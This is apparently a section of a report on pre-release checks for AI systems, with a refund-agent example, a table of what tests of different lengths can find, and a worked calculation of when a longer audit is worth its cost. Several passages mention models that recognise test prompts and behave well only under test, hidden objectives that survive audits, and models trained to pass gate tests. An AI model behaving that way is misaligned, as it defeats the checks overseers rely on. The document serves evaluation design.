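OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It says demanding stronger evidence slows releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, but the company calls this an aspiration.

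### A procedure for choosing the check

Most organisations can't build anything like Control Room, but they can choose their checks more carefully. For example, an online shop might want to update its customer-service agent tomorrow. The agent can look up orders and issue refunds.

The shop should start with the claim its decision depends on. It can test whether the new agent issues a wrong refund in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but nobody can test whether the agent "is safe". By the rule of three, the shop needs 3,000 conversations without a wrong refund, which takes ten hours at 12 seconds each, run one after another. If the judge catches only 18 of 20 planted errors, the shop needs about 3,300 conversations.

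The shop should then ask which mistakes it could undo. It can limit the size of a wrong refund and perhaps recover some of the money, but it cannot take back a customer's address once the agent has given it to someone else. Sometimes the best use of the day is to make the decision easier to reverse. The shop could require a person to approve any refund above $50, and let the agent see only the orders of the customer it is talking to. Setting up these limits takes less time than running a test thorough enough to justify going without them.

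The next step is to list what has changed since anyone last examined the system closely. If only the system prompt is new, earlier findings about the model's abilities probably still hold, but findings about its behaviour may not. The EU Code likewise lets developers rely on earlier assessments that are still appropriate to the model's risks. The list should also include changes in the agent's permissions and in who uses it. Mythos Preview was more dangerous than its predecessor partly because of broader access.

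The shop can now look for the quickest check that could change its decision. If the manager would release the update whatever a test showed, the shop has no reason to run that test before tomorrow's decision. The quickest useful check might be to ask the agent for another customer's address 50 times in different ways, which takes ten minutes. If the agent reveals the address even once, the shop would stop the release. If it never does, the shop can spend the rest of the day testing refunds. Before each test, the shop should write down what result would stop the update, because it may be tempted to change the threshold after a marginal result.

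Finally, the shop should record what nobody has verified, because people may otherwise remember only that the agent passed. For example, it might write that the agent made no wrong refunds in 3,300 simulated conversations, but that nobody tested conversations in Spanish, customers who attempt fraud, or sessions longer than 50 messages. It should also record who will deal with each gap and by when.

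Larger developers can repeat this procedure as a model develops. The EU Code calls for lighter tests at set points, such as when a model reaches a new stage of training or more people get access to it, and for deeper assessment when the results warrant it. It also requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

### What each length of time can find

The table gives rough judgements based on the cases described so far. It assumes that the tester has suitable access and knows what kind of fault to look for.

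| Failure | An hour | A day | A week | A month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | A diff usually finds it, if someone saved the full input | Removal tests show which line matters | Tests of lines that cause the fault only in combination | Little more, unless the change was never recorded |
| Serving fault | Found if it affects many requests or leaves unmistakable signs | Found at 1% of requests, with prompts the healthy model rarely gets wrong | Found at 1% of requests with ordinary prompts | Found at about half that share |
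| Common bad behaviour (1 run in 100) | 95% chance of seeing it in 300 runs | Almost certain to appear; comparison with the old version | Effects of memory and longer conversations | Slow effects on users |
| Rare bad behaviour (1 run in 100,000) | 0.3% chance in 300 runs | 7% chance in 7,200 runs | 40% chance in 50,400 runs | 88% chance in 216,000 runs |
| Hidden capability | One success proves it; failures show little | Existing benchmarks find what the model does readily | More attempts, better tools and better prompts | Purpose-built tests and extra training, but no firm upper limit |
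| Hidden objective | Leads from unusual prompts, or a probe for one suspected aim | Sometimes found with the training data or model internals | More leads followed up, though a good disguise may survive | Still no way to rule one out |
| Organisational failure | An alarm that nobody acted on, if someone looks for it | Whether staff followed a procedure in one case | The history of one incident, if the records are complete | The first signs of a pattern across teams |

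Parallel runs can shorten these times for rare behaviour, but not for organisational failure, because people have to read company records and interview staff.

The table also shows when testing is the wrong response. A company that fears a hidden objective cannot rule it out in one day, so it should spend much of that day limiting what the model can access. A company does not need to wait a month to check for a bad setting.

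### When a longer audit is worth the delay

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new system has a serious fault. A one-hour check catches 60% of such faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound systems. If the result is clean, the company can spend another month on an audit that would catch 90% of the faults the first check missed.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 have the fault. The check catches 30 of them and misses 20. It passes 855 of the 950 sound systems, so 875 systems pass in all. The chance that a system that passed has the fault is 20/875, or about 2.3%. In symbols, if p is the chance of a fault beforehand, d the detection power of the check and f its false-alarm rate, the chance that remains after a clean result is

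r = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The audit would catch 90% of the remaining faults, so it has about a 2.1% chance of preventing the loss. It is therefore worth the delay only if

cost of the delay < r × c × L,

where c is the share of remaining faults the audit catches and L is the loss a fault would cause. If the loss would be $10 million, the company should accept the delay if it costs less than about $206,000. This total has to include the auditors' fees. At the $300,000 that *Frontier AI Auditing* gives as the lowest estimate for a level 1 audit, the loss would have to be more than about $14.6 million even if the delay itself cost nothing.

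The quick check flags 125 of the 1,000 systems, and 30 of those have the fault, so an alarm raises the chance of a fault to 24%. If the long audit catches 90% of these faults too, it is worth up to $2.16 million, more than ten times as much as after a clean result. It is therefore usually better to use the quick result to decide whether to start the long audit than to treat every system the same way.

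| Situation, with a possible loss of $10 million | Most that the audit and delay are worth |
|---|---|
| No quick check | $450,000 |
| Alarm from the quick check | $2.16 million |
| Clean quick check | $206,000 |
| Clean quick check, but the audit catches only 30% of remaining faults | $69,000 |
| Clean quick check, and monitoring and rollback prevent 80% of the loss | $41,000 |
| Clean quick check, with both of these changes | $14,000 |

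The 30% figure accounts for the possibility that both methods miss the same faults. If the hour-long check and the month-long audit both consist of prompts that the model can recognise as tests, a faulty model may behave well throughout both. In the worst case, the audit catches nothing that the check missed, so it has no value after a clean check. An audit that examines training data or records of real use is less likely to miss the same faults.

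A high overall detection rate for the audit limits how many faults both it and the check can miss. If the audit would catch 45 of the original 50 faults, it misses only five, so it must catch at least 15 of the 20 that the check missed. But this holds only if the rate applies to the faults the system might really have, and a rate measured on planted faults may be far too high.

Monitoring and rollback reduce the value of the audit because they reduce the loss it could prevent, but only if the company can notice the loss early and stop it. If the fault would let a thief copy the weights, rollback prevents none of the loss and the figure stays at $206,000.

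The audit can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly blocks 5% of sound systems, then after a clean quick check it has a 4.9% chance of blocking a sound system, more than twice its chance of catching a faulty one. If a wrongful block costs $1 million, false alarms reduce the value of the audit by about $49,000.

The result depends most on the chance of a fault before any testing, which nobody knows well. If that chance is 1% instead of 5%, the audit after a clean check is worth about $40,000. If it is 20%, the audit is worth $900,000. The company should do the calculation for several plausible values. If the best decision is the same for all of them, it does not need a better estimate. Otherwise, it can release the system to a small group while the audit runs. If that group is 5% of users and the loss is proportional to the number of users, a fault would cost $500,000 instead of $10 million.

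### The dispute over fast gates

Supporters of fast gates argue that these checks stop blatant failures with little effort. In the example, an hour's work prevents an average loss of $300,000, though about one time in ten it raises a false alarm that someone has to follow up. The recent incidents give this argument some support. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Anthropic still considers its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview worthwhile, despite what it missed.

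Critics worry about what people do once a system has passed. In the example, a pass only cuts the chance of a fault from 5% to 2.3%. If staff then trust the system with work where a fault would do 2.2 times as much damage, the expected loss is about the same as before the check. If a fault would do more damage than that, the expected loss is higher than before. Developers may also train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on the tests at the gate, which makes each successive pass weaker evidence that a system is free of faults.

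A quick check can also replace a deeper one. Early versions of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, and California's policy advisers recommended independent audits too. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither state's final law included an audit requirement. A developer in either state can pass its own check and report incidents on time without an outside audit of the model.

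Most of the danger that critics rightly see in an hour's check comes from letting a pass permit too much. A pass should permit only a small next step, such as staff use with restricted permissions or release to 1% of users, and it should lapse when the model, its settings or its access change. The people who run the check should also occasionally plant known faults and publish how many it catches. Otherwise, if the check has never failed a model, it is hard to tell whether the models were all sound or the check doesn't work.
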